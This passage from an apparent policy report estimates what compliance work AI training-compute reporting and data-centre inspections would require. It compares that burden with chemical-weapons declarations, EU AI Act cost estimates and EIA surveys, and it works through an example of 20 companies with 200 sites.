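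Customers can also divide their work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that all of a cloud's customers could be working for one organisation, which could run parts of a job in sequence or at the same time. A developer could rent from three cloud companies, each of which would see only its own part. Only the developer would have the total for the whole job, so a rule about training runs has to apply to developers even if cloud companies report their chips.

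### Why good records did not make chemical declarations free

Erben and colleagues make a strong version of the claim that AI reporting would be cheap. They argue that computing is so expensive that any major developer will keep careful track of it, which makes estimates of training compute "possible and easy to perform internally". They acknowledge that AI companies publish little about their internal processes, and that much of the paper's guidance relies on limited data and informal conversations with employees.

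Chemical companies had good records too, but BIS assumes that gathering the figures takes 5.1 of the 5.3 hours a UDOC declaration requires. Companies could not simply reuse their environmental reports, because those covered different chemicals and quantities.

Existing data centre reports have a similar problem. The EU requires operators with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, data traffic and waste heat, among other things. These figures help identify large sites, but they do not show how many AI chips a site has or the size of any model trained there.

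Some chemical companies prepared declarations from sales figures and had to correct them. An AI company could make a similar mistake by using the most convenient record, such as its cloud bills. If it reserved 10,000 chips for 30 days but left half of them idle, the bill would show 7.2 million chip-hours, and a declaration based on it would report twice as much computing as the company used.

A site with 100,000 chips that records nine counters per chip every second collects about 78 billion readings a day. Even with that much data, someone has to write software that selects the right chips and dates, removes readings from other jobs and adds up the rest.

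AI companies have one advantage over chemical companies because they can reuse this software. A chemical plant may have to collect figures from several departments each year, while an AI company can run the same program again as long as its systems and the rules stay the same. If a company with ten sites spent 1,000 hours (an assumed figure) writing and testing the software, its first declarations would take an extra 100 hours per site. Later ones might take only a few hours, so a company's first declaration could be a poor guide to its yearly costs.

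### What officials expect AI reporting to cost

In 2024, BIS estimated that AI reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, but it did not explain how it reached that figure. If 15 companies reported, the highest number in BIS's range, each would spend an average of about 83 hours a quarter.

The 5,000 hours is more than the 3,698 hours that BIS allows for all American chemical declarations and related requests, even though these involve hundreds of filings. The difference probably reflects BIS's follow-up questions, which would have covered the ownership of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as well as security and safety tests. BIS could have returned an incomplete answer for correction within 14 days, and the company would have had seven days to answer any follow-up questions. Chip telemetry would have helped with very little of this work.

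By October 2024, companies had already told the Commerce Department about their safety tests, training plans and large clusters, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). Some of this information came from the mandatory survey in January 2024. BIS could have drawn on this experience, but the draft contains no figure for how long companies took to complete the survey.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, cited the 5,000 hours when it objected to quarterly reporting and asked for annual reports instead. The dispute no longer mattered after President Trump revoked the executive order behind the draft rule. In February 2026, a regulation-tracking website listed no final version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*.

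For the EU, the most detailed estimate comes from a think tank. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) used a strict draft of the law from the European Parliament, which differs from the final version. It estimated these costs for each model:

| Cost | Model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP | Model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Extra testing by the company | €362,500 | €644,042 |
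| Testing by outsiders | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| **Total** | **€823,662** | **€1,414,243** |
| Share of investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The figure for the company's own testing at 10²⁴ FLOP is based on an assumed five extra staff for three months on San Francisco salaries. The Future Society based the other figures on interviews, costs in similarly regulated industries and the Commission's 2021 assessment. It called the results "back-of-the-envelope" calculations and used them to argue for stricter rules.

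The percentages are probably too low for many developers. The Future Society counted the full price of the chips toward a single model, but a company can use its chips for several models or rent them. By its method, a model like GPT-4 costs about €457 million to develop and about €1 million to bring into compliance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took somewhat more computing, apparently cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Spending €1 million on compliance for a model like that would equal a few per cent of the training cost.

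None of the three costs covers reporting how much computing the model used. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notifying the Commission among several duties, including technical documentation, a copyright policy, risk assessment and incident reporting. If a developer has to test a model for three months, the hours spent calculating its training compute probably add little to the work.

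Estimates of how many hours compliance takes are hard to find for New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 on frontier developers, and the EU's energy reporting rules. The United States may soon have better evidence on data centres. In March 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) began three voluntary trial surveys. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around the US capital, and asked each to report on at least one data centre.

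The questions include electricity use, floor area, cooling and servers. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) said it would run a second round in at least three more states and then develop a mandatory survey. BXA tried its chemical forms with only nine companies before its rules took effect. EIA's group is much larger, so asking its members how long the work took could produce a far better estimate.

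EIA has also proposed a yearly energy survey of factories and invited comments on it in May (EIA 2026). It expects 4,500 respondents to spend a total of 8,484 hours on about 60 questions, according to PRIA's *EIA Rolls Out Annual Factory Energy Use Survey*. That is about 1.9 hours and $179 each. A factory can probably copy many of the answers from its energy bills, so the survey is a reasonable comparison for a form that asks only about a site's location and chips, but a poor one for a form about training runs.

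### An example with 20 companies and 200 sites

Suppose 20 companies have 200 sites between them. Each site files one declaration a year, which takes 12 hours, about as long as BIS allows for a Schedule 2 chemical declaration. Inspectors make 40 visits a year, as BXA assumed for the American chemical industry in 1999, so they visit each site about once every five years. Each visit takes between 211 hours of work, the figure implied by chemical companies' reported costs, and 577 hours, BIS's official figure.

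The second column of figures makes each declaration take ten times as long.

| | 12 hours per declaration | 120 hours per declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 200 declarations | 2,400 hours | 24,000 hours |
| 40 inspections | 8,440 to 23,080 hours | 8,440 to 23,080 hours |
| **Total** | **10,840 to 25,480 hours** | **32,440 to 47,080 hours** |
| Average per company | 542 to 1,274 hours | 1,622 to 2,354 hours |
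| Declarations as a share of the total | 9% to 22% | 51% to 74% |

If each declaration takes 12 hours, inspections take most of the time, so telemetry could save little. Even if declarations took no time, the total would fall by only 9% to 22%. At 120 hours each, declarations take more time than inspections, even when an inspection takes 577 hours. The two take equal time when a declaration takes about 42 hours and an inspection takes 211, or when a declaration takes about 115 hours and an inspection takes 577.

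The total time also depends on how often companies report. If each site filed a 12-hour declaration every quarter, declarations would take 48 hours a year per site and 9,600 hours across all sites, which is more than the lower estimate for inspections. Good software would help most with quarterly reporting, because a company could use it four times a year.

If inspectors visited every site once a year, inspections would again take companies more time than declarations, at 42,200 to 115,400 hours compared with 24,000 hours for the slowest declarations in the table.

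The example covers sites but not models. If each of the 20 companies also spent 333 hours a year answering questions like BIS's, the total would rise by 6,660 hours, though some of that work would overlap with the site declarations.

The cost is small for the companies involved. At $300 an hour, the totals in the table come to between $3.3 million and $14.1 million a year, or about $160,000 to $710,000 per company. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $710,000 is 0.14% of revenue.

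The inspection hours are the weakest part of the example because they come from chemical plants, where inspectors check tanks, pipes and batch records. Counting chips in a data centre could be quicker, particularly if inspectors can compare serial numbers with an inventory, but checking what the chips had computed could take much longer.

### Costs outside the example

Staff time could be a minor cost if an inspection interrupts a training run. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a cluster of 100,000 would have cost about $3.1 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $1.7 million a day, excluding electricity and staff. Stopping the cluster for one day would cost more than the staff time for all 40 inspections in the example. At 577 hours per inspection and BIS's rate of $56.52 an hour, that staff time comes to $1.3 million.

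A short pause would do much less damage. Hardware fails so often in large clusters that developers already have to design their training to recover from interruptions. When Meta trained Llama 3, failures about every three hours reduced efficiency by only an estimated 1%, according to Erben and colleagues. An hour's stop would cost the owner of the 100,000-chip cluster about $71,000. Inspectors might avoid a pause altogether by counting chips while they run, or by visiting between training runs. At least one chemical company stopped production for safety reasons during an early inspection, but a data centre would have fewer such reasons.

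Security reviews would add staff time that the example doesn't include. A list of a company's largest clusters, with details of how it protects them, would help anyone trying to steal a model. Security staff would have to check each answer before it left the company, and decide which rooms, screens and network diagrams inspectors could see. BIS asked the public for advice on how to collect and store the answers.

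Declarations would also require legal work. A cloud company would need to know whether its contracts allowed it to report a customer's activity. A developer would need to know whether an updated model counts as a new one, which Erben and colleagues describe as a critical question for notification. Developers update some models frequently, so this question could come up many times a year, whereas a chemical company seldom has to ask whether its product has become a different chemical.

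Nobody has a good way to estimate what exposing secrets would cost a company. Advance notice of a training run could tell a competitor when to expect a new model and roughly how much its developer is spending. Erben and colleagues prefer the method based on chips and time as the main measure because it reveals less than the one based on parameters and data. But they also want developers to report both results, because a large gap between them could expose a false declaration. Requiring only the result based on chips and time would make reporting safer for companies, but it would also make a large run easier to hide.
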